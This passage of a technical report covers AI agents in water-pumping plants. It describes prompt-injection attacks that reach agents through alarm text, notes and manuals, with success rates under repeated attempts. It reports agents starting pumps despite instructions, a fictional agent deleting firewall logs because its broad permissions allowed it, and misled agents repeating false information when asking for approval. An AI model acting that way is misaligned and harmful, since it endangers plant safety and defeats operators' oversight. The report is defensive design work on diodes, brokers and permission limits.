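An agent that writes daily summaries could read the same old alarm thirty times in a month. One that checks the alarm list every minute would read it 1,440 times in a day. The owner can lower the count with little effort by having the tool server return only new alarms.

It is a poor assumption that repeated readings of one text are independent. Suppose that 2.87% of injected texts always work on a model and the rest never do. A text chosen at random would then have a 2.87% chance of causing harm, however often the agent read it. The average over many texts would still be 41.3 successes per 1,440 readings, because each text that worked would work every time.

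Real attacks fall between these two cases. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight.

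The difference suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the success rate. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. Even without safeguards, the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A success rate measured in one setting can therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

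The 2.87% from OpenAI's test is therefore only a starting point for estimating the pumping site's rate. The site's alarm messages, tools and permissions make it a different setting from the test, and an attacker may get one attempt or hundreds. An outsider who can fill in a failed-login field can try a new wording every few seconds unless the login page limits attempts, but a supplier who hides a sentence in a manual may have to wait months for the next edition to try another.

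### Plant text and incidents in working plants

None of these tests used text from a real historian, alarm system or controller. The SCADA tests had realistic tools, but the injected instructions came from a PDF and web pages. Watson and colleagues made up the sensor logs and technicians' notes they used, and their models only wrote documents. The results therefore do not measure how often an injection would succeed against an agent in a plant.

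Text from real plants could make attacks easier or harder. Many alarm fields are short, which leaves little room for the kind of persuasive story that attacks on GPT-5 required. But alarm messages often contain legitimate instructions, such as "check strainer before restart". Ignoring them all would make a model less useful to operators, while taking them seriously might lead it to accept a false one.

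Zhou and colleagues used commercial PLCs, but their agents were attackers from the start, so the results do not show whether a sentence in an alarm could turn a maintenance agent into an attacker.

Their equipment would suit the missing test, though. Researchers could take an alarm history from a working plant, remove anything that identifies the site, and add injected text within the real limits on length and characters. An agent with ordinary maintenance tools would then answer operators' questions while connected to a test PLC. Zhou and colleagues judged success from process evidence hidden from their agents. The same method would detect a pump starting even if the agent's answer did not mention it.

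Such a test should include the same questions without injected text, to count how often an agent makes a wrong change by itself. It should also report every attempt, including the failures that the SCADA demonstrations left out. Before giving an agent write access, an owner could run a small version of the test using the site's own alarm templates and a spare controller.

These studies also document no confirmed injection attack on an agent in a working plant. Cross cites EchoLeak, a weakness in the office software Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions could extract data without any action by the user. An agent on a utility's office network faces similar risks to its data, whether or not it has a network route to the pumps.

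A plant might also mistake a successful attack for a model error, since the SCADA log would show only a valid write. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the full text of the alarms and notes the agent read before acting.

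## Keeping the agent outside: one-way export and brokered access

Even the best current models sometimes follow injected instructions, so an owner may prefer a design in which a misled agent cannot operate equipment. The agent stays on the office network or in the DMZ and receives data from the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" for this transfer. The plant sends out the data an AI system needs, or an intermediary handles the system's requests, without giving the system standing access to OT.

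The table compares three such designs.

| Design | What enters the control network | What leaves it | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Nothing | A copy of readings, alarms and notes | Commands and attacks through the link | Missing data, injected text, theft of the copy, bad advice |
| Brokered queries | Requests from a fixed list | Selected current values | Writes and free-form queries | Flaws in the broker, stolen credentials, bad advice |
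| Read-only aggregation server | Read requests, which stop at the server | Current values from old devices | Direct contact with devices that cannot check a sender | False readings, injected text, bad advice |

### Copying the historian through a one-way link

NCSC recommends copying data from the plant's historian to a second historian in the DMZ through a secure one-way transfer. Office systems then query the copy through a web interface with strong authentication and never connect to the original. An agent can use the same interface with a read-only account. The pumping site already copies its historian data to the DMZ through a firewall, so the owner could replace that link with one-way hardware without changing the agent.

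A diode alone can't copy a historian, because a historian is a database that answers queries. A *unidirectional gateway*, as defined in NIST's glossary, does this job by combining one-way hardware with software that replicates databases and imitates protocol servers and devices.

*Unidirectional Security Gateways* (Ginter, 2013) describes a pair of boxes, one with a fibre-optic transmitter and no receiver, the other with a receiver and no transmitter. A program on the plant side queries the historian like any other client and sends the results over the fibre. A program on the far side inserts them into a second historian. For a Modbus device, which has no database to copy, the far-side program stores the latest values and answers queries in the device's place.

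Another method uses two proxies to imitate both ends of a TCP connection. TCP, which carries most web and database traffic, requires the receiver to acknowledge the data it gets. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a design in which a proxy inside the plant acknowledges the data as if it were the destination, then forwards the data over the one-way link. A second proxy outside acts as the sender towards the real destination. The plant's software therefore gets an acknowledgement even if the link then loses the data.

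With either method, an agent outside the network cannot reach a pump through the link. Its model has to stay outside too, because replies from a model API could not cross the diode.

### Lost data and late repairs

On an ordinary network, a receiver that misses a packet requests it again. A diode blocks that request, so the sender has to include enough redundant data for the receiver to recover lost packets.

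Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, measured how well this works. They built a diode from about $70 of network parts and sent 125 megabytes of random data through it 10,000 times for each setting. These are some of their results on Linux:

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| netcat, which has no protection against loss | 93.89% |
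| UDPcast without error correction | 77–83%, depending on speed |
| UDPcast with the most error correction tested, at limited speed | 100% |
| lidi with its default 2% of repair data | 99.29% |
| lidi with 50% repair data | 100% |
| pydiode, the researchers' own program, sending everything twice | 100% |

A plant that sent one such file a day with netcat would lose about 22 a year. Even 10,000 successes in 10,000 transfers are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.03%.

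In tests with a simpler program, nearly all the packet loss occurred because the receiving program read incoming packets too slowly. The lost packets tended to be close together, so a duplicate sent straight after the original could be lost too. For this reason, pydiode sends a block of 100 packets before repeating any of them. Slowing the transfer did not always reduce the loss.

A small plant produces data far more slowly than these tests did. If the pumping site recorded 200 tags every three seconds at 16 bytes each, it would need more than a day to fill one test file. Bursts are more likely to cause trouble, such as when the historian resends several hours of readings. Story and den Besten also point out that commercial suppliers publish no reliability data, so an owner has to ask for figures or count records on both sides.

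Historian software can fill gaps later. OPSWAT's *Optimizing AVEVA Pi Historical Backfill*, a manual for one commercial diode, describes a program that keeps resending recent history because it can't detect what is missing. The receiving program compares each block with its database and adds any missing values. OPSWAT suggests resending the past four hours at up to 5,000 values a second, but the program skips the latest 30 minutes to avoid problems with how the historian processes new data.

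At the pumping site, one round would cover 3.5 hours of 200 tags, or up to 840,000 values, and take just under three minutes. A lost reading would therefore normally reappear about half an hour later. If the receiving side were down for six hours, the four-hour window would leave a gap of about two hours until someone requested that period separately. The owner can extend the window to a week, but longer rounds put more load on both historians. If the receiving program falls too far behind, it discards all 5,000 blocks waiting in its buffer.

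New tags can also arrive late. According to OPSWAT's *AVEVA PI Connector*, the plant side resends its list of tags at an interval between 12 minutes and two hours.

For an agent, missing records are more dangerous than late ones. If the link lost the record of a night-time alarm, the agent could correctly report that the copy contains no alarms, and the planner would conclude that none had occurred. The plant can number its alarms in sequence, so that a jump from 311 to 313 reveals a missing one. The tool server should report such jumps, along with the time of the newest reading, so that detecting them does not depend on the model.

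### Products that only resemble a diode

Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways Guide* (2025) warns that some suppliers call software-only products "unidirectional gateways". Waterfall has a commercial interest in the distinction because it sells hardware-based gateways, but NIST's definition also includes hardware.

Software can still enforce a useful outbound policy. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) uses network segmentation and encrypted connections to keep clicks on a cloud dashboard from reaching the control network. The paper calls this "diode-like" and does not claim the assurance of one-way hardware. A wrong setting or a software flaw could open a path back into the control network, whereas hardware with no transmitter for return traffic would stay one-way.

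Some products with one-way transfer also handle replies. The OPC Foundation's product listing *MetaDefender Bilateral Security Gateway* (2026) advertises strictly one-way data flows but also describes a proprietary "bilateral mechanism" for the replies that databases and historians need. A buyer should ask exactly what can return to the plant and which component limits it.

Sellers also tend to overstate how strongly official guidance supports hardware. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* describes the NCSC principles as heavily emphasising a "Push-Only" architecture and recommending one-way hardware to enforce it. NCSC wants outbound-only traffic where possible, but it accepts a one-way protocol and network rules as the simplest form of this. It suggests that sites with high threats or high risks may wish to consider hardware, and it describes brokered access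 for outsiders who need to reach OT equipment.

Cost is the main objection to hardware diodes. Story and den Besten cite prices above $100,000 for some commercial models. Their own parts are cheap enough for a utility to try one-way export before buying a commercial diode, but a homemade one comes without vendor support. Their Mac test computers crashed repeatedly during long runs, although the Linux machines did not.

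### Brokered queries for current data

The historian copy is enough for most planning questions. But during a disturbance, the agent may need a value that the owner does not export or that falls in a gap in the copied data. A broker in the DMZ can fetch it without giving the agent a connection to the SCADA server.

NCSC wants connections to start inside OT, and the pumping site could arrange this as follows. The agent logs in to the broker with its own credentials and leaves a request. A small program in the SCADA zone connects out to the broker every ten seconds, collects one request, reads the value with a read-only account and sends back the answer. It accepts only these requests:

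| Request | What the agent can specify |
|---|---|
| Current tank level | Nothing |
| Run state of both pumps | Nothing |
| Codes of active alarms | Nothing |
| Recent tank levels | A whole number of minutes, from 1 to 60 |

This list allows 63 different requests, and an engineer could test them all in an afternoon. The program inside the plant writes the query, so no text from the agent reaches the SCADA server. By contrast, a tunnel to a general tool server passes on any tool call that server accepts.

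The agent may wait up to ten seconds for the program to collect its request. If the SCADA server polls the controllers every three seconds, the reading is at most about three seconds old when the program sends it. That is recent enough for a tank that falls by 20 centimetres an hour. The ten-second interval also protects the SCADA server, because an agent stuck in a loop could cause no more than six queries a minute.

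The list contains no write commands, which follows NCSC's advice that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe OT equipment but not directly control it. A firewall that can read the industrial protocol could also enforce this rule by blocking write commands.

Access can be temporary too. An operator could open the broker when a disturbance begins, and it would close automatically after 30 minutes. Someone who stole the agent's credentials to get live readings for an attack would then find it closed most of the time.

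Unlike a one-way link, a broker lets requests into the control network. The program in the SCADA zone has to interpret each request, and a flaw in that program could give an attacker a foothold. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping the program short and the requests it accepts simple, but can't remove it as a diode would.

### Aggregation servers in front of old devices

A broker may have to get its data from old controllers that accept commands from anyone who can reach them. An aggregation server can keep other machines from connecting to such devices directly. It collects values from several of them and makes them available through OPC UA, an industrial protocol that supports encryption and logins.

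Not every aggregation server is safe for this purpose, because ordinary ones often let clients write to devices as well as read from them. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 publications on aggregation and on connecting old equipment, and found only three that focused on security.

Their own program, SigmaServer, separates clients from the old devices. One part polls the devices over Modbus or unprotected OPC UA and puts the values in a shared store. Another part answers clients from that store, over encrypted connections that require a login, so a client's request never reaches a device. The current version has no write function, although the researchers plan to add one. Each device also has its own network port, so a firewall could let the agent's tool server read the tank PLC but not the pump PLC.

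Sain and colleagues tested the server in a laboratory copy of a plastics factory. In all 14,287 measurements, the value a client received matched the value the test device had sent. The delay ranged from 2.6 to 24.7 milliseconds, although the paper's conclusion gives it as below 2.6 milliseconds. The researchers argue that their test client was too slow to show the server's true speed.

An agent would not notice either figure, because polling adds much more delay. If the server and its client each poll every *T* seconds and one transmission takes *t* seconds, the age of a reading is at most:

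```
direct connection:            t + T
through the server:       2 × (t + T)
```

With three-second polling and negligible transmission time, the server raises the maximum age from three seconds to six.

The server can't check whether a device's reading is true. In the researchers' attack scenario, someone posing as a maintenance technician plugs a small computer into the old devices' network and alters the Modbus replies on their way to the server. Operators then see a safe temperature while the machine overheats. An agent would receive the same false value even over an encrypted, authenticated connection, because that connection protects data only after it reaches the server.

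SigmaServer also reads each tag's name and description from OPC UA devices and can pass on text values. The paper describes no filter for this text, so an instruction hidden in it could reach an agent.

### What a content check keeps and removes

All three designs can carry harmful text outwards. The owner can limit this with the kind of known-good check NCSC recommends, using a schema that lists the fields a record may contain and the values allowed in each.

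Suppose the pumping site's flow alarm produces the record below. The contractor has again put an inspection request in the meter's description, and the operator has typed a genuine note.

| Field | Full record | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:07:31 | The same |
| Alarm code | LOW_FLOW | The same, because it is on the list of codes |
| Flow | 11.2 litres per second | The same, because it is between 0 and 60 |
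| Operator's response | 02:19, J. Harris | 02:19 |
| Device description | "Well-field meter", then the contractor's request | "Flow meter 1", from the site's own list |
| Meter status, in encoded form | A status number and a line of text | The status number |
| Operator's note | "Strainer half blocked, cleaned it. Same as after the May storm." | Removed |

A rule that checked only the length of the encoded status field would let the line of text through. The program should decode the field, keep the number if it is on the list of valid numbers, and drop everything else.

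The agent can still work out from the checked record that the flow fell at 2:07 and that an operator responded 12 minutes later, but it can't tell that the strainer was blocked or that the same thing happened in May. It might suggest a failing pump instead, and a technician could spend the morning on the wrong machine.

The operator could recover part of this by choosing a cause, such as "strainer blocked", from a fixed list. The agent could then count blockages over the year, although it would still miss the connection with the storm. Ordinary code could also fetch the original note and display it beside the agent's answer on the planner's screen. The planner would then get the full explanation without the note ever entering the model's context.

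Labelling free text as untrusted keeps more information than removing it but protects less well, since attacks often got past the labels in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Labelling is reasonable if the agent has no tools and a person also reads the original records.

A check also needs a rule for records that fail it. If the check discarded the whole record, an attacker could hide an alarm by putting an invalid value in one field. Replacing that field with "withheld" and passing on the rest is safer.

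The check works best inside the plant, before the one-way link, so that the text it removes never reaches the DMZ. OPSWAT's historian software can leave chosen attributes out of the copy, but OPSWAT lists this setting on the receiving side. That side can't send instructions back through the diode, so the text has already crossed by the time the software drops it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend audited staging buffers for data on its way to business networks. Staff can use such a buffer to examine what the check let through before the agent reads it.

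No schema can detect a false number within the permitted range. If the real flow were 30 litres per second, a forged reading of 11.2 would still pass.

### Advice as a way back into the plant

In a 2013 paper, Ginter, who works for Waterfall, describes attacks on the copied historian as "immaterial to the industrial process". That claim is too strong, because it holds only if nobody changes the process based on data in the copy.

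The same paper explains how equipment suppliers can support a plant behind a one-way gateway by watching live pictures of its screens and giving advice by telephone to staff on site. An agent's advice can reach the plant the same way. Suppose an intruder in the DMZ changes the copy to show the tank at 4 metres when it is at 2.3. The agent recommends a lower starting level to save electricity, the planner phones the control room, and the operator makes the change. The intruder has influenced the pumps without sending anything through the diode.

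This route is much harder to exploit than a network connection. It is slow, the controller's limits still apply, and the operator has a live screen that shows the tank at 2.3 metres. The screen helps only if the operator looks at it, so the agent should include the readings behind each recommendation and their times. An operator can check "Tank at 4.0 metres at 02:10" in a few seconds, but is more likely to accept "the tank has ample reserve" without checking.

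CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own observations. They also suggest putting an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. That process works for next week's pumping schedule but is too slow for a disturbance at night.

Missing advice is harder to check than wrong advice. If an injected sentence makes the agent omit an alarm from its summary, the operator has no recommendation to compare with the screen. The agencies warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed. Operators should therefore continue to work from the SCADA alarm list and use the agent's summary as a supplement.

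### The copy as a target

One-way export moves plant data to a place that more people can reach. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan an attack with a more targeted physical effect. A diode protects the plant from the DMZ but does not stop someone in the DMZ from stealing the exported data.

The simplest protection is to export less. CISA and ASD's ACSC refer to exporting the "required features or summaries", which need not include every reading. Hourly averages cut the tank-level data from 28,800 values a day to 24 and still show how demand changes over a week. They would hide a five-minute pump stoppage, so the owner might keep detailed readings for a few days and only averages after that.

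An intruder could also alter the copy, as in the example of the tank. A checksum like the one pydiode uses detects transmission errors, but anyone who changes the data can calculate a new one. For stronger protection, a program inside the plant can sign each batch of readings with a key that never leaves the control network, and the tool server can check the signature before it gives the readings to the agent. The tool server has to read the original signed batches, because editing any value invalidates the signature. An intruder who takes over the tool server can still bypass the check, so the operator should compare important readings with the live screen even when the signatures are valid.

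## Running the agent inside: local models, limited tools and approved writes

An agent outside the control network can't do every job. If a storm cuts the pumping site's internet link, the operator may want help with many alarms at once but be unable to reach a hosted model. Some owners also want an agent that changes settings itself. Both uses put the agent at level 3 or below, close to the equipment.

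### Hardware for a local model

A plant can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its learned parameters for anyone to download. In the forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*, one Ignition user had connected the software to Claude but, for data-security reasons, could not use it. Another suggested using the company's own server to run a model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

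Memory usually decides which models a plant can run, because a model is fast only if its parameters fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A rough estimate is:

```
memory  ≈  parameters × bytes per parameter  +  working space
```

The Qwen model's 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 3090 24GB* gives the same figure and suggests trying the model on a card with 24 GB.

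That leaves 6.5 GB of working space, most of which holds data about each token in the context. If each token needs 100 KB, a day of tank levels, recorded once a minute at ten tokens per reading, would take about 1.4 GB. A question that included a pump manual and a week of alarms might reach 50,000 tokens and take 5 GB. The card could answer only one such question at a time, so a second operator with another would have to wait.

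| Model size | 4 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 120 GB | 240 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 5,600 GB |

Rounding parameters to 4 bits costs some accuracy, so the owner should test the rounded version rather than rely on published scores for the full version. The last row shows the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model. Even at 4 bits, its parameters would fill 18 cards of 80 GB each.

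*How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a more realistic setup for a utility. Caktus, a software consultancy, serves two open-weight models from a workstation with two high-end GPUs, over a private network with no public address. McNulty and Copeland point out that buying, configuring, testing and maintaining the machine adds overhead, and that this won't suit everyone. A plant would also need a plan for when a GPU fails.

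### How local models compare with hosted ones

The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists wider gaps on other tests, with a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking ability.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones. Questions about a plant's own pumps are more like a private benchmark, since no developer has seen them. The owner should therefore expect the longer lag and test the model on past faults with known causes.

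These comparisons use the best open models, which are often too large for a single GPU. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer GPUs trailed the frontier by a year or less. A model about a year behind is probably good enough to find a page in a manual or explain why a pump tripped.

Small open models did badly at resisting prompt injection in the tests by Watson and colleagues. An owner who replaces a strong hosted model with a small local one may therefore make the agent easier to mislead through an alarm message.

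### Risks that go away and risks that stay

| Risk | With the model on site |
|---|---|
| A provider or gateway changes a reply | Gone, if the agent has no other outside connection |
| A provider stores plant data | Gone, though the site's own logs still need protection |
| The provider has an outage or withdraws the model | Gone, but the site's own hardware can fail |
| Text in plant data misleads the agent | Remains, and may be worse with a small model |
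| The model makes a mistake | Remains |
| Someone tampers with the model or its software | Remains, and the owner now has to check the files |

NCSC uses "contamination" to mean malicious code, altered data or insecure settings that enter a trusted network, for example through an infected laptop or a vulnerable update. A model file can introduce the same problems. An engineer at the pumping site could download the file on the office network, compare its checksum with the developer's, and test it on a separate machine. The engineer would then put it on the update server in the DMZ, from which the level 3 machine fetches it. Some model file formats can run code when software loads them, so the engineer should choose a format that holds only data.

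A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the developer published. To check that the model gives good advice, the engineer also needs to run each new version on the site's set of past situations.

The software that runs the model needs security updates more often than the model itself. NCSC calls choosing not to update a device "self-established obsolescence". A local model's parameters stay the same until the owner replaces them, so test results remain useful for longer than they would with a hosted model. The local model may still word its answers differently each time.

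### Four limits on a pump-speed change

Moving the model inside doesn't limit what the agent can do to the pumps. Suppose the pumping site fits pump 2 with a variable-speed drive, so that operators can set its speed as a percentage. At 4:30 in the morning the pump is running at 70%, and the agent concludes that 95% would fill the tank before breakfast. The owner could have set any of four limits, listed here from strongest to weakest:

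| Limit | What happens to the request for 95% | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No writes | The agent can only tell the operator | Bad advice |
| One tag, with a fixed range and rate | The PLC refuses it | A poor choice within the range |
| Proposal in the change process | An engineer reviews it during the day | The reviewer misses an error |
| Confirmation by the operator | The pump speeds up if the operator agrees | The operator agrees out of habit |

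The order depends on how far each limit relies on someone noticing a mistake. The first two still work when everyone is asleep.

To rule out writes, the owner needs to both leave write tools off the tool server and give the agent's SCADA account read-only rights. An update to the tool server might add a write tool, and an agent that can run its own code might bypass the tool server. In either case, the SCADA server would still reject the command.

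If the owner allows writes, the PLC could accept a speed between 65% and 85% from the agent, in steps of up to five percentage points, at least ten minutes apart. Going from 65% to 85% would then take at least four steps and half an hour, which gives an operator time to intervene. The PLC should refuse a request for 95% rather than reduce it to 85%, because such a request suggests something is wrong.

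The lower speed limit is as important as the upper one. A pump's pressure falls roughly with the square of its speed, so at half speed it produces about a quarter as much. That may be too little to lift any water to the hilltop tank, in which case the pump would churn and heat the water inside it. An engineer therefore has to set the speed range from the pump's actual performance. The PLC is the best place to enforce that range, because the limits then hold even if an intruder controls the tool server or the SCADA server.

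For a lasting change, the agent could enter a proposal in the plant's change process, such as running pump 2 at 80% from five to eight on weekdays. An engineer checks the proposal against the pump's data sheet and the electricity tariff, then enters the approved schedule in the PLC, so the agent needs no write access to the SCADA server. The agent must not be able to edit a proposal after approval, or it could change the 80% to 95%. NCSC warns that attackers may use maintenance procedures to hide malicious activity, so the engineer can't assume a proposal is sound just because it came through the change process.

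Operator confirmation is the quickest human check but the weakest, because one person may have only seconds to decide. An owner who uses it should also keep the PLC's range limit, so that a request for 95% fails even if the operator approves it.

### Why permissions are stronger than instructions

The owner could instead write "never run pump 2 above 85%" in the agent's instructions. The model receives that rule as text, together with the alarms and notes, and may follow something else in that text instead. In veganmosfet's tests, neither standing instructions nor a warning in the tool description stopped the models from starting a pump.

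The SCADA server or the PLC enforces permissions outside the model. It checks the account and the value against its rules, and no wording in the agent's context can change the result of that check.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-written with CISA, NCSC and three other agencies, also warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. In one of its fictional cases, an organisation gives a software-patching agent broad write access. A user outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

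A permission is useful only if the agent can't change it. The agencies advise owners to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. At the pumping site, this means the agent's account must not have permission to edit SCADA users, the PLC's limits or the tool server's settings. The agencies also describe how an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply when software checks permissions only at start-up. If an operator withdraws the agent's write access at noon, the SCADA server should refuse a write command from the agent at 12:01.

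Stating the permitted speed range in the agent's instructions is still worthwhile. The agent will then rarely request a speed outside it, so each refused request is worth investigating.

### Separate identities and low-risk first uses

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They also want a register of approved agents, and systems that deny access to any agent not on it. They recommend replacing passwords that never change with credentials that expire when the job ends.

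Suppose the pumping site has one agent that explains alarms and another that adjusts pump speed. If they share an account, the first agent can also change the speed, which is risky because it reads alarm messages and contractors' notes that may contain injected text. Operators also could not tell from the SCADA log which agent had made a strange change. Separate accounts solve both problems. The agencies also suggest separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Even if the reader passes only numbers to the actuator, a misled reader could pass on a bad number, so the PLC still needs to keep the speed within its set range.

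The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They wrote this guidance for IT environments and refer readers to the December 2025 guidance for AI governance in OT. But a plant has even more reason than an office to start with low-risk tasks. In the ordinary sense of the term, these would include explaining an alarm or finding a page in a manual, but not changing the speed of a pump that supplies a town.

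They also advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping the task. In the pump example, a timer in the PLC that raises the pump speed at five every morning would do most of what the agent does, and an engineer could fully test the timer in an afternoon. The agent is worth its risk only if it handles situations that a timer can't, such as a holiday or a burst main.

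NCSC's rule is that monitoring and analytics systems should only observe OT equipment. It bases this on separation of duties, the principle that no single system or person should have complete control over a critical function. An agent that analyses demand and also sets pump speeds breaks the rule. Splitting it into one component that analyses demand and another that sets the speeds helps, but the analysis still determines the speed. Full compliance requires a person or conventional automation to choose the speed.

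### What an operator needs to see

When an owner relies on confirmation, the quality of the check depends on the screen. "Raise pump 2 to meet morning demand?" gives the operator nothing to judge. For a request to go from 70% to 80%, a better screen would show:

| Item | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Pump 2 speed, 70% to 80% | The tool call |
| Current state | Tank at 2.1 metres at 04:30 | The SCADA server |
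| Permitted range | 65% to 85% | The PLC |
| Expected result | Tank at 2.4 metres by 07:00, or 1.9 with no change | A fixed calculation |
| Text the agent relied on | Contractor's note, 22:15 | The original record |
| The agent's reason | "Morning peak expected" | The agent |
| End of the change | Back to 70% at 08:00 | The tool call, with a timer in the PLC |

Ordinary software fills in every row except the agent's reason, because a misled agent will write a misleading explanation. In attacks by Choi and colleagues, the agents repeated the attacker's false information when they asked for approval.

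Better explanations from the model may not solve this. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that language models often operate opaquely and call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for OT. The operator can compare a tank level with a gauge but has no such check on the model's reasoning.

An operator's approval should cover one command with one exact value. It should expire after a few minutes, because the conditions that justified it, such as the level in a tank, will change. If the agent asks to change a pump's setting from 70% and the operator doesn't answer, the pump stays at 70%.

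### When approval becomes a habit

Most of the evidence on how people treat an agent's requests for approval comes from programmers. Liu and colleagues found that most of the coding sessions they observed ran with approval switched off, but those users had chosen poorly secured gateways and may be less careful than most. The result also doesn't show how carefully people read requests when approval is on. Control-room operators may behave differently from programmers.

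Operators will probably get into the habit of approving proposals without reading them if wrong ones are rare. If the agent makes 20 proposals a day and one in 500 is wrong, the operator would see a wrong one about every 25 days. Someone who approved everything without reading would be right 99.8% of the time, and on most days careful checking would make no difference. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a related problem with false alarms from AI, which add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further errors.

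The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. The pumping site could let the agent make changes of up to five points within the PLC's range without approval, and require approval for larger ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an injected sentence could cause it to treat a change as too minor to need approval.

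The same agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a human as well when they are high. Additional agents, like any second reviewer, help little against false data that all of them read.

An owner can also measure how often operators approve wrong proposals. The software could occasionally insert one, such as slowing the pump while the tank is nearly empty, and discard it even if the operator approves. If the operators reject all 30 such tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If they approve five, the owner knows that confirmation does not reliably stop wrong proposals.

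### Keeping safety systems independent

The pumping site's safety controller, which stops the pumps at high pressure, is there for the day when everything else has failed, including the agent, the operator and the pump PLC. Engineers estimate its value with a simple product:

```
dangerous events per year  =  demands per year × chance of failure on each demand
```

A demand occurs when the pressure passes the limit and the controller has to act. If this happens once every ten years and the controller fails once in 100 demands, the main would reach dangerous pressure about once in 1,000 years.

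This calculation assumes that whatever causes the demand doesn't also disable the controller. If the agent could change the pressure at which the controller acts, one bad decision could speed up a pump and remove the protection at the same time. The safety controller therefore needs its own pressure sensor and its own means of cutting power to the pumps. The agent should have no network route to the controller. The controller can send its status outwards for display, and maintenance staff can bypass it with a physical key.

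An agent can weaken the protection without touching the controller. If it ran the pumps so close to the limit that the controller had to act ten times a year, the same failure rate would produce a dangerous event every ten years. The agent's permitted range should therefore stay well below the trip pressure, and the owner should treat every trip as a fault to investigate.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They also ask owners to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. At the pumping site, the operator on duty should be able to cut off the agent's write access with one switch and know what the pumps will do next.

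### The case for more autonomy

Requiring a person to approve every decision has real drawbacks. Many small sites have nobody on duty at night, so a proposal made at 3 a.m. waits until morning. A tired operator who approves everything adds delay but not much safety. Plants also routinely let PLCs act without approval. If software can check an agent's command as reliably as it checks a set point, requiring a person's approval as well is hard to justify.

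One such check is to simulate a command before carrying it out. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues tried this in *Neuro-Agentic Control* (July 2026). They used recorded data from Secure Water Treatment, an experimental plant for security research, and added artificial disturbances to one tank's level.

A forecasting model from Google, TimesFM, predicts the tank level for the next 24 time steps. If the forecast passes 1,000 millimetres, a hosted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Ordinary code discards any proposal that would add water or exceed the permitted rate. It then calculates the effect of the others:

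```
new level  =  forecast level − drain rate × number of steps drained so far
```

The code picks the proposal with the lowest peak. If no proposal improves on the forecast, it does nothing.

The researchers ran 15 trials and compared TimesFM with two older types of forecasting network, LSTM and TCN. They report that the system prevented a breach in 33.3% of trials with TimesFM, 26.7% with LSTM and 13.3% with TCN. But many trials had no forecast breach to prevent:

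| Forecasting model | Trials with a forecast above 1,000 mm | Trials in which draining brought the forecast below it |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

LSTM succeeded every time it predicted a breach, so the reported percentages don't show that TimesFM controls a tank better. The tests also measured each system's success by its own forecast and moved no water, so they don't show whether a real tank would have overflowed.

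The language model sometimes suggested adding water to a tank that was about to overflow. The system carried out none of these suggestions because a filter of a few lines of code blocked them. The published tables don't give the number of dangerous proposals, so the filter's success rate is unknown.

The filter relies on the same readings as the language model. Two of the three kinds of disturbance imitated faulty sensors, and two of the five TimesFM successes came from those trials. In a real plant, the water might have been at a normal level, and draining the tank would have been a mistake. A simulation that starts from a false level can't reveal that the level is false. Detecting the error requires a second source, such as the pressure gauge at the base of the pumping site's tank.

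Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their simple formula leaves out changes in inflow, pressure surges and sensor delay. Their control cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough to control a tank but much too slow to respond to a pressure wave in a pipe.

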